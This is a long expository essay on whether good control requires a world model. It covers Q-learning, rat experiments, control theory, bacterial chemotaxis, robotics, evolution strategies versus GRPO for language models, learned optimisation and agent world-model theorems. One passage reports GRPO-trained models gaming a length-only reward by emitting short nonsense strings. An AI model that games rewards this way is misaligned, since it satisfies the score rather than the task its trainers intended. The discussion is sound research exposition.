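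Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number it holds for any action in that state. The discount, γ, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The learning rate, α, sets how far the old number moves towards the new estimate.

Consider a corridor of five cells, with a reward of 1 for stepping out of the fifth. All the numbers start at zero, the discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1, so each correction replaces the old number completely. The learner walks straight through five times. After each run, its numbers for stepping forward are:

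| Run | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first run, only the last step changes a value. On the second, the learner steps from cell 4 into cell 5, which already has a value of 1, so cell 4 gets 0.9 × 1. The value moves back one cell per run and reaches the first cell on the fifth run, as 0.9⁴, or 0.656. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first cell would have a value of only 0.02 by then.

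A learner that follows these numbers seems to walk towards a reward that is still out of sight, guided by summaries of past runs such as the 0.656. That number is arguably a prediction, since it estimates future reward, but it contains no information about the second cell, the exit or what the reward is. This is what "model-free" means here, although researchers have found planning inside some agents trained without an explicit model. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the numbers become correct if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably. In a world that stays the same, a Q-learner can therefore end up choosing as well as a perfect planner.

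### A blocked corridor

The difference appears when the world changes. Suppose a side passage also leads from the first cell to the same reward in seven steps. Its value at the first cell is 0.9⁶, or 0.531, so a learner that has tried both routes prefers the corridor. Then a wall is built between cells 4 and 5, and any run that reaches it ends without a reward.

A planner with a map walks into the wall once, removes one connection from the map, recalculates and takes the side passage on its next run. If someone tells it about the wall beforehand, it avoids even that failure. The Q-learner's first failure lowers only cell 4's value to zero. The first cell still has a value of 0.656, so the learner enters the corridor again on the next run, and this time cell 3's value falls to zero. The drop spreads back one cell per run, as the earlier increase did, so the learner wastes four runs before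 it values the corridor less than the side passage. A learner that had never tried the side passage would have no value for it and would have to find it by accident.

The Q-learner also cannot use information about the wall, because its table does not store which cell leads to which. It can use only rewards and the states it has reached.

### Do rats know what the lever is for?

Experimenters can test for this difference in animals by changing the value of an outcome and watching whether the behaviour that used to produce it changes at once. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Later, away from the lever, they made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods. They then gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it produced no food.

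Rats with an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing a lever pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. The test gave no food, so the rats could not learn during it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had never experienced pressing followed by food they disliked, so a model-free learner's stored value for pressing should have been as high as before. To press less, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever gives this food and that this food is now bad, so they had at least a small model.

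In 1982 Adams found that whether rats keep pressing a lever for food that has lost its value depends on how much they have trained. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the food lost its value, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. With practice, pressing had apparently become a habit, which a store of past values would explain. Rats can therefore behave like planners or like model-free learners on the same task.

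To explain this, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain contains both systems and follows whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. A planner makes good use of a few experiences, because it can use each fact it learns in many calculations. A model-free learner is unreliable at first, because values take many trials to spread backwards, as in the corridor. After long training its stored values are dependable, whereas the planner still adds some error at each step it calculates ahead. Control therefore passes from planning to habit. The account also explains why actions close to the food, such as going to the food tray, stay sensitive to the food's value for longer than lever-pressing does. The planner has fewer steps to calculate for these actions, so it accumulates less error.

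Studies of brain lesions support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits, remain sensitive to a food's value even after long training. This is better evidence for the two systems than for the proposed rule for choosing between them, which Daw and his colleagues supported mainly by simulating known results. Overtraining also produces habits less reliably in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which it failed to do so.

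### What does it cost to have no model?

The corridor suggests that a model saves experience, and a few mathematical results say how much. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied a standard problem from control theory, in which the next state depends linearly on the present one:

next state = A × state + B × input + noise

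The controller has to keep the state near zero, but the matrices A and B are unknown. A model-based method applies random inputs, estimates A and B from how the state responds, and calculates the best controller as if the estimates were exact. Policy gradient, the model-free method, adds random noise to the controller's inputs and shifts the controller towards the variations that were followed by lower cost, which makes it a numerical version of the law of effect.

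After N runs, the model-based method's shortfall from optimal performance is at most proportional to nd/N, where n is the number of state variables and d the number of inputs. No method in the class studied can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Policy gradient's shortfall is at least proportional to T²dn³/N, where T is the number of steps in a run. With 10 state variables and 20 steps, policy gradient needs about 40,000 times as many runs for the same result, if we ignore the constants.

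Policy gradient improves a great deal if it compares each result with a good baseline, which is an estimate of the result to be expected anyway. With one common baseline, the factor in this example falls to 200, and with the best one it falls to 5. But Tu and Recht gave the method exact baselines, and calculating those requires knowledge of how the system behaves, so the learner with the narrowest gap had been given some of the information a model would provide.

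The proof covers a convenient case in which inputs carry no penalty, the controller can cancel the whole state at every step, and N is very large. Practitioners commonly say that model-free methods need more data but do better in the end, because a planner that uses a wrong model keeps making bad plans. The theorem doesn't test that claim, since its world is linear and the model-based method fits a model of the right form.

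The gap is much smaller in problems with few enough states to list in a table. When Tu and Recht wrote, the best guarantee for a model-free method was worse than the best one for a model-based method by a factor that depended on the length of an episode but not on the number of states or actions. In 2020, Zihan Zhang, Yuan Zhou and Xiangyang Ji removed most of that gap with a model-free method whose guarantee matches the best possible one in the long run.

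In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) found a far larger gap when there are too many states to list. They constructed a family of problems, each H steps long, for which the number of runs a model-based learner needs grows only as a power of H. If a model-free learner uses far fewer than 2^H runs, then on some problem in the family it has at least a one in three chance of falling short of the best possible result by more than half the maximum reward. For H = 30, 2^H is about a billion.

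The result depends on how "model-free" is defined. Here, a model-free learner receives only the scores that a fixed set of candidate value functions or policies assign to a situation, not the situation itself. If every candidate scores two situations the same, the learner cannot tell them apart, even if they lead to different places. The definition covers Q-learning and policy gradient, but in a small problem with a complete table, the scores lose no information about the situation, so the result implies no gap there.

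The model-based learner also starts with an advantage, because Sun and colleagues assume that the true model is among its candidates. That is a stronger assumption than having the best value function among the model-free learner's candidates. They also show that a richer set of value functions can reveal the hidden information, in which case the bound no longer applies. So the theorem shows that a model can save exponentially many trials when the learner already knows roughly what form the model takes, but not that a learner in an unfamiliar world can build a model from scratch in few trials.

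### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Gradient descent trains almost all large neural networks, so it matters whether conclusions about natural selection carry over to it. Commenters on Douglas's essay disagreed about this, because gradient descent has no population but, like natural selection, works locally and with little or no foresight. The resemblance is exact in the special case where each type's fitness is fixed. Under the replicator equation, the shares of the types then change in the direction that raises average fitness most steeply, given a suitable measure of distance. This need not hold when fitness depends on what the other types are doing.

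Natural selection and gradient descent get their information differently. Selection can act on a mutation only after it exists in an organism. Gradient descent uses the network's own equations to calculate how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and it does this for billions of weights at once without trying any of the changes. This is a sort of forecast, but it covers only one small step and predicts only the error on the training examples, not the effects the trained network will later have in the world.

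Training language models by reward combines selection among variants with gradient steps. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm scores them and takes a gradient step that makes the better ones more probable. The answers vary and compete, much as responses do under the law of effect, but a single set of weights produces them all.

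Evolution strategies randomly vary a model's weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to language models with billions of weights. In each round they made 30 copies of the model, added a different random change to every weight of each copy, and scored the copies on the task. They then adjusted the original model by an average of the 30 changes, in which changes from better copies counted more and those from worse-than-average copies counted negatively. No copy carries over intact to the next round, so this isn't quite natural selection, but the method uses only the scores, without calculating a gradient.

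Many researchers had thought evolution strategies hopeless for models with billions of weights, and earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for far smaller models. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, an evolution strategy raised the score of a model with three billion weights from 10% to 60.5%, while the best GRPO run reached 32.5%. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, but the evolution strategy did not. They suggest that an evolution strategy can reliably reward a trick only if the trick still works after random changes to every weight, though they had no direct evidence for this.

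A method that needs only a score can also work with scores that are hard to use in standard gradient training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes rewarding a model for the relation between its answer to a question and its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Standard gradient training works on one example at a time, which makes this relation hard to train.

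The claim that evolution strategies beat GRPO has not held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. On Countdown with a small Llama model, the evolution strategy scored 15.2% and GRPO 37.6%. For the same model, Qiu and colleagues had reported 16.8% for the evolution strategy and at most 14.5% for GRPO. The two groups' scores for the evolution strategy are close, so their disagreement in this case seems to be mostly about how well each ran GRPO.

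Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged an older skill. While a model learned Countdown, its accuracy on a test of common-sense sentence completion fell by about 10%, and it kept falling after Countdown scores had levelled off. Accuracy on that test stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

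Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain why the weights move so far. They trained a model with four billion weights on four tasks in turn. The evolution strategy did slightly better than GRPO on three of the tasks when they trained each separately, yet it moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far, in a nearly unrelated direction. Most weights hardly affect the score on a given task. A gradient leaves such weights almost alone, but an evolution strategy changes every weight at random in every round, and with 30 copies the changes don't average out to zero. The useless changes add up to a random walk, whose length should be about

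distance = α × √(number of weights × rounds ÷ copies)

where α is the size of the step. With their α of 0.00075, 30 copies and 100 rounds, this gives about 87, and they measured 87.28. After 400 rounds it gives 173, and they measured 173.00. Movement towards the task therefore accounts for very little of the distance.

Population geneticists would call this drift. Variants that don't affect fitness also wander at random, and faster in small populations. The side effects were mixed, though. In the run by Hoy and colleagues, under the evolution strategy general knowledge fell by 3.7 percentage points and instruction following rose by 2.2, while under GRPO general knowledge rose by 0.8 points and instruction following fell by 1.3. Drift on other tasks also varied a great deal between repeated runs.

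Gradient descent and natural selection both lack foresight, but their side effects differ. Methods that test random variants, such as natural selection, keep changing features of a system that don't affect its score, whereas gradient descent mostly leaves those features as they were.

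## Is every good controller already a model of what it controls?

Ashby's homeostat steadied itself by rewiring at random, and a Q-learner stores only how much reward its actions have brought, so both seem to manage without a model. But Ashby later set out with Conant to prove that good control requires one, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They concluded that an engineer designing a regulator can safely begin by building a model, and that the brain must model its environment. If they were right, there would be no point in asking how well a process without a model can control anything.

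### What Conant and Ashby proved

Their set-up consists of a system, a regulator and an outcome that depends on both. Each state of the system has a fixed probability. The regulator responds to each state with an action, perhaps at random, and a fixed rule gives the outcome for every pair of state and action. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

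Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives a lower entropy.

Consider a greenhouse where nights are freezing, mild or hot with equal probability. The regulator can turn on the heater, wait or open the vents, and the temperature inside turns out as follows:

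| Night | Heat | Wait | Vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | right | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too hot | right | right |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | right |

A regulator that always waits gets each outcome a third of the time, so the entropy of the outcomes is 1.58 bits. The entropy is 0.92 bits for one that always opens the vents. A regulator that heats on freezing nights, waits on mild ones and vents on hot ones gets the right temperature every time, so the entropy is zero.

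The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose the regulator tossed a coin between waiting and venting on hot nights. The greenhouse would be too hot one night in six, and the entropy would rise to 0.65 bits. When a regulator mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, the entropy can always be lowered by making one outcome more likely at the expense of another, so an optimal regulator never does this. It can still toss a coin between waiting and venting on mild nights, because both give the right temperature. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves exactly one action for each state.

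In the theorem, "model" means only this function from states to actions. The regulator's actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping".

### Why the title claims too much

A function can discard most of its input. A greenhouse regulator that opens the vents on both mild and hot nights is also optimal, although its actions no longer distinguish between them. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) notes that a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model of any system, however complex. He also points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to work out.

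A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagined a town whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that does nothing gets a very predictable outcome, so it would qualify as good under the theorem. Likewise, if cutting off the water would kill the plants in any weather, the greenhouse regulator could reduce the outcome's entropy to zero by always doing so, and this single fixed response would count as a model of the weather. Wentworth replied that one can construct a variable whose entropy is lowest when expected utility is highest, but he conceded that the original proof doesn't work with it.

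The theorem also doesn't describe what is inside the regulator. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* stresses that the theorem concerns only the relation between the regulator's inputs and outputs. A weather simulation and a box with three levers could implement the same function.

Most everyday controllers fit the set-up badly, because they respond to errors that have already happened. Conant and Ashby call this method "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since it can never remove all variation. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat when its blood cools, but ordinarily the skin senses cold air first and the cow warms itself before its blood temperature falls. They say much of their argument still applies to control by error. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling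 anything. The essay's author answered that the theorem describes a toy model and is probably useless for building better thermostats. That seems fair, but it leaves little of the original advice to engineers.

### When a memory has to be a model

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages, first giving the regulator a clue about the system's state instead of the state itself. If the regulator maximises expected utility and never varies its response needlessly, its action depends only on the probabilities that the clue implies for each state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the same for a regulator that minimises entropy. In both versions, the regulator behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities, but it need not have done so.

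Wentworth divided the information into two batches to show that something inside the regulator must be a model. The regulator sees the first batch, stores some of it, and later sees the second batch and acts. The question is what it has to store from the first batch.

Suppose the greenhouse regulator reads a barometer in the evening and receives the price of fuel at midnight. Different barometer readings mean a 10%, 40% or 70% chance of frost. Heating is worthwhile if the chance of frost exceeds the cost of the fuel divided by the value of the plants. If this ratio is always one half, the regulator needs to store only whether frost is more likely than not, and it can treat 10% and 40% alike. But if the ratio could be anything, it might be one quarter, which makes heating right at 40% and wrong at 10%, so the memory must distinguish the two. If two different readings both mean 40%, a memory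 that distinguishes them wastes space. The smallest memory that always allows the best decision therefore records the chance of frost and nothing else about the reading.

Wentworth's conclusion needs four conditions:

- the decisions must be optimal
- information must arrive in stages
- storage must be as small as possible
- later information must be able to make any difference in the stored probabilities matter.

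This result does concern the inside of a controller, and Richens and colleagues have since looked for world models in agents trained on many tasks. But a regulator that is very good without being optimal can have a cruder memory. The memory also holds only the probabilities of states. The effect of heating on a greenhouse is built into the rule that turns the stored probability and the fuel price into an action, and the theorem doesn't require that rule to take the form of a model.

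### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a different theorem that does apply to error correction. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it for linear systems in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (1976). The theorem covers controllers that completely remove an error despite a continuing disturbance, and still do so if the system's properties change slightly. Such a controller must use feedback from the quantity it regulates, and its feedback loop must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

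Suppose a car with cruise control meets a steady headwind that would slow it by 10 km/h without correction. A simple controller might add enough thrust to recover 4 km/h for each km/h of shortfall. The shortfall e then satisfies e = 10 − 4e, so the car stays 2 km/h too slow. Raising the factor from 4 to 9 halves the shortfall, but no factor removes it, because this kind of controller adds extra thrust only while the car is too slow.

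An integral controller adds up the error over time. It keeps opening the throttle while the car is too slow and stops only when the shortfall is zero. By then the added throttle has made up the missing 10 km/h. This also works for a heavier car or a weaker engine, provided the loop stays stable. A controller that measured the wind and applied a calculated correction could also get the speed right, but any calibration fault would leave the speed off.

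Once the error is zero, the controller receives no signal, but it must keep producing the thrust that cancels the wind. An integrator can cancel a steady wind because its output, like the wind, stays constant without any input. If the wind rose and fell once a minute, the controller would need a part that oscillates by itself once a minute.

The "internal model" is therefore a model of how the disturbance behaves when left alone. For a steady wind, it is a store that keeps its value. An engineer can read the wind's strength from that value, but no part of the controller calculates what would happen if it opened the throttle further.

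### What does a bacterium model?

Biologists often describe *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions. But the mathematical models they write down are simple dynamical ones, as Wentworth observes in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Chemotaxis, the way the bacterium finds food, is a good test of what the richer description adds.

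*E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it facing in a new, largely random direction. The cell is too small to reliably compare concentrations of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with the recent one. If the concentration rises during a run, the cell tumbles less often. Runs towards the source therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell drifts towards the source without any record of where it is.

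The comparison has to work in both weak and strong solutions. When experimenters suddenly add aspartate, the cells almost stop tumbling at first. The tumbling rate then returns to its old level, although the aspartate is still there. This is exact adaptation. Uri Alon and colleagues reported in 1999 that changing the amounts of the proteins involved greatly altered the resting rate of tumbling and the time the cells took to adapt, but not how exactly they adapted. (Adaptation to serine, another amino acid, is less exact.)

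Tau-Mu Yi, Yun Huang, Melvin Simon and John Doyle explained this in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Bacterial Chemotaxis through Integral Feedback Control* (2000). They analysed an existing model of the chemistry, by Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler. In it, active receptors promote tumbling, and attractant makes them less active. One enzyme adds small chemical tags, methyl groups, to the receptors at a steady rate, and the tags make the receptors more active again. A second enzyme removes tags only from active receptors. In simplified form,

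rate of change in methylation = k × (resting activity − present activity)

Methylation stops changing only when activity returns to its resting level, whatever the concentration, so the methylation level is the accumulated error, like the throttle setting in the car. Yi and colleagues also showed that adaptation this robust requires integral feedback, so the internal model principle holds here.

But the model it identifies is modest. The disturbance is the background concentration of attractant, and the integrator matches it because both stay constant if nothing changes them. The methylation level also carries information about the world, since it reflects the recent concentration. But the loop holds steady the activity of the cell's own receptors, which keeps them sensitive. Reaching the food is a separate outcome that comes from the longer runs. Nothing in the cell represents where the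 food is or what another second of swimming would bring, so the cell can detect that a direction is wrong only after swimming that way.

### What a bit of information can buy

Both the methylation level and the memory of the barometer carry information about present or recent conditions. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what such information can achieve in a single step:

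entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy a blind action can remove + I(X; C)

An action is blind if it doesn't depend on the system's state. The mutual information I(X; C) is the number of bits by which knowing the state, X, reduces uncertainty about the controller's choice, C, or vice versa.

Suppose a switch is on or off with equal probability, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A controller that cannot see the switch's position cannot make it any more predictable. If the controller can see the position, it can flip the switch only when it is on, so that the switch always ends up off. One bit of information then removes one bit of entropy.

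Information often helps less than this. In a game from *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible, that is, to have the lowest possible entropy. A player who sees none of the digits can achieve 4.94 bits at best. Seeing the first digit reduces this to 4.85 bits, and seeing two digits reduces it to about 4.64. With four digits it is still 2.83 bits, and with all five it is zero.

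An observer can also use the bound in reverse, to infer how much a controller must know. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines the blind term as the most bits that a blind action could remove from any starting distribution, not only the actual one. In the string game this is 1 bit, because if 00000 and 11111 were the only possible strings and equally likely, a player who always entered 11111 would always get 00000. So anyone who removes all 5 bits in the real game must have at least 4 bits of information about the string.

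Some systems can't be controlled without information about their state. In a chaotic system, small differences grow, so uncertainty increases at every step unless the controller measures the state. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every available action adds at least λ bits of uncertainty per step, the controller needs at least λ bits of measurement per step to keep the system in place. However, *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the general version of their bound for many steps as very weak. That version leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and present actions, so it shows only that some strategy obeys the limit.

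A controller can have information about the state without having a model of consequences. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* treats mutual information as probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. A player who sees the computer's whole string and enters its exact opposite has all 5 bits of information but gains nothing from them. The essay also compares earplugs, which block sound without any information about it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which detect the incoming sound and produce its inverse.

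The switch makes the difference clearer. Suppose someone swaps the controller's two wires, so that "flip" leaves the switch alone and "leave" flips it. The switch now always ends up on. The controller still has its one bit of information and the entropy is still zero, but the result is always wrong. Like the Q-learner in the blocked corridor, the controller could not use the information if it were told about the swap, because it has no representation of what its actions do.

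*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) replaces entropy with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce a given output, and runs into a similar problem. A simple output under regulation narrows down the simplest worlds that could have produced it, but does not in general show that the world and the regulator share information. The paper therefore turns to a probabilistic version of the claim.

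### Robots and a steam engine

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that explicit models get in the way of simple intelligence and that it is "better to use the world as its own model". Earlier robots typically built a description of the room from sensor data, planned a path through it and then moved. The room might have changed by then. Brooks built his robots from layers that connect sensing directly to action. The lowest layer steers away from obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and a higher one sends it towards distant places. Each layer keeps working even if the layers above it stop.

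One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from offices. Its parts coordinated largely by responding to physical events they could sense. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. The hand needed no signal that the arm had found a can, so the robot would also take a can that a person handed to it, although nobody had planned for this.

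Brooks's case is strong for tasks where the surroundings supply all the information needed for the next action. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, objected in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that much of what people do depends on things they cannot currently perceive. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, developed in Brooks's own laboratory, supports Kirsh's objection. It used the same general approach as Brooks's robots but built a map of landmarks so that it could return to places it had visited.

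In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder uses an older example, the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the late eighteenth century. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms that carry heavy balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms partly close the steam valve. When it slows, the balls drop and the arms open the valve. Van Gelder contrasts this with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and repeat.

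An obvious reply is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. At a steady speed it certainly indicates it. For arms of length l hinged at the spindle, turning at ω radians per second, the angle θ from the vertical satisfies

cos θ = g ÷ (l ω²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms half a metre long hang at about 44° at 50 turns a minute and about 60° at 60 turns. Van Gelder answers that the match holds only when the speed is steady. While it is changing, the arms lag behind the engine even as they alter its speed through the valve, so each continuously influences how the other changes. He thinks the equations for this mutual influence explain the governor completely, and that calling the angle a representation adds nothing.

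William Bechtel, another philosopher, replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses that information. Much of their disagreement is about the word "representation". The two largely agree on how the governor works, and neither describes it as predicting anything.

Watt's governor also regulates speed less exactly than the internal model principle requires. When the engine's load increases, the valve has to stay further open, so the arms must hang lower, which they do only at a lower speed. James Clerk Maxwell noted in *On Governors* (1868) that a device that keeps changing the power for as long as the speed is wrong will bring the speed back exactly. Such a device is an integrator. Watt's governor could do without an internal model in Francis and Wonham's sense only because engine owners tolerated a small error.

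### Reading beliefs into a water tank

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that systems such as Brooks's robots seem to have no model, but prove a theorem that applies to all of them. The theorem describes what an observer can consistently attribute to a system, so it doesn't depend on finding a model inside it.

The paper describes an agent and its environment as machines that affect each other in discrete steps, without randomness. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a "regulating set", a non-empty group of states that the system never leaves once it has entered.

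A small water tank is an example. It runs dry at level 0 and overflows at level 5, so levels 1 to 4 are good. In each step, the level rises by one if the valve is open and falls by one if it is closed. A float then opens the valve at level 1 or 2 and closes it at level 3 or 4. If the system starts with the valve open at level 1 or 2, or closed at level 3 or 4, it stays within these four combinations of level and valve position, so they form a regulating set.

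Virgo and colleagues define an agent's belief in a given state as the set of environmental states that accompany it in the regulating set. The open valve's belief is that the level is 1 or 2, and the closed valve's is that it is 3 or 4. The theorem is that such beliefs always change as a reasoner's would, except that they may lose precision, since an agent may forget what it doesn't need. Someone who knew that the valve was open and the level was 1 or 2 would expect the level to become 2 or 3. If the float then indicated a high level, they would conclude that it was 3. The valve closes, and its new belief is "3 or 4", which is correct but less precise.

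The theorem needs so few assumptions because a regulating set, which the system never leaves, is mathematically the same thing as a set of beliefs that always update consistently. The theorem works in both directions, so it cannot distinguish controllers with models from controllers without them. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a doorstop, which holds a door open without ever changing state. Under the theorem, it has one permanent belief, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. They call such a model trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. A detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues place many simple robots and simulated creatures in between, and conclude, against Conant and Ashby, that designers need not begin with a model.

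They also state that the beliefs belong partly to the observer, who decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. Different choices give the same valve different beliefs. In the tank, the step from "1 or 2" to "2 or 3" uses the rule that an open valve raises the level, which the observer knows but no part of the valve stores.

### Which sense of "model" does each result support?

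The results require different things of a controller, under different conditions:

| Result | What the controller must have | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | One action for each state of the system | It sees the state, achieves the lowest possible entropy and has no needless randomness |
| Wentworth | A memory equivalent to the probabilities of the states | Its decisions are optimal, its memory is minimal and later information can make any difference in probability matter |
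| Francis and Wonham | A part that behaves like the source of the disturbance | The system is linear, and the error disappears even if the system changes slightly |
| Touchette and Lloyd | Information about the present state | It removes more entropy in one step than any blind action could |
| Virgo and colleagues | States to which an observer can assign consistent beliefs | It keeps a deterministic system within the good set |

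None of these results shows that a good controller must be able to predict what an action would lead to, as a planner must. Wentworth's result comes closest because it requires a memory that represents the world accurately, but even there the controller could look up its action in a fixed table.

Good control requires responses that have the right effects, but those responses can be built in. The cruise control opens the throttle when the car is slow because an engineer knew this would speed it up. The bacterium tumbles less when attractant rises because natural selection favored that response. Reversing either connection would make the controller fail, as an ordinary automatic pilot does when connected backwards.

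## Does selecting for competence produce a model inside the agent?

Natural selection has no model of the world, but it produced rats, which can have at least a small model of what a lever does. It also produced *E. coli*, which predicts nothing. The training loop of an AI system, the procedure that changes the system according to its scores, might likewise produce a system that contains a model. Researchers have tried to work out when this is likely, and whether a sufficiently capable agent must contain a model however it came about.

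### When is searching cheaper than storing responses?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed some conditions in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which discusses mesa-optimisers. They assume that good performance in an environment always takes some minimum amount of optimisation, measured in bits. Training can supply those bits by tuning fixed responses. It can also build a system that searches for a response whenever it meets a new situation. Their simple model of the trade-off is

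optimisation per situation = (P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Here P is the total optimisation that training can supply, N is the number of situations that each need different behaviour, and x is the amount of searching the system does itself in each situation. Training uses f(x) of P to build a system that can do that much searching. It has to divide the rest among fixed responses for all N situations, whereas the system can apply its whole search to the situation it is in.

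Suppose that P is 1,000 bits and f(x) is 5x². The best amount of search then depends on how varied the environment is:

| Situations | Bits per situation with fixed responses only | Best possible bits per situation | Of which search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Search adds almost nothing with ten situations, but with 1,000, training does best to put everything into the ability to search. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with plants and animals. Evolution has to spread its tuning of a plant over all the conditions the plant might meet, so the plant's responses stay simple. An animal with a nervous system can work out a more complex response from what it senses at the time.

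They call this a toy model, and it assumes that no two situations share a response. That assumption strongly favours search, because a good rule of thumb often covers thousands of situations. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, for instance.

Search can also be useful in an environment that hardly varies, because a search procedure may be shorter than the answers it finds. For example, a general method for solving mazes takes up less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favours short programs, a system trained on only one maze might learn to solve any maze.

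But training has to reach such a system through small improvements, as natural selection did with the eye, and a search procedure may not improve the score until much of it is in place. It also has to be a type of system that could contain a search procedure. A recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself, could contain one, but a table that stores every answer separately, like a Q-learner's, can never become one.

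The argument gives a reason to think training might build something that adapts on the spot, but this doesn't always require a model. Ashby's homeostat adapts to new conditions by physically trying different settings. If mistakes do little harm, natural selection could equally well build a trial-and-error learner. The case for a model is stronger when the system has to get the answer right before it acts, as a chess player does.

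### How can an agent's choices reveal a model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) try to prove that a model is necessary. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every such combination.

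The agent receives goals and acts on them. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also combine several simple goals in order, or allow alternative sequences of them. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For example, if a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, its goal allows two sequences of three simple goals each, so its depth is 3.

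The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and an ideal agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 40% of the time. The theorem is that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate each P with

error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. Reducing this bound tenfold therefore takes goals about a hundred times as deep. An agent with δ = 0.5 needs depth 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. For any δ below 1, the error approaches zero as the depth n grows.

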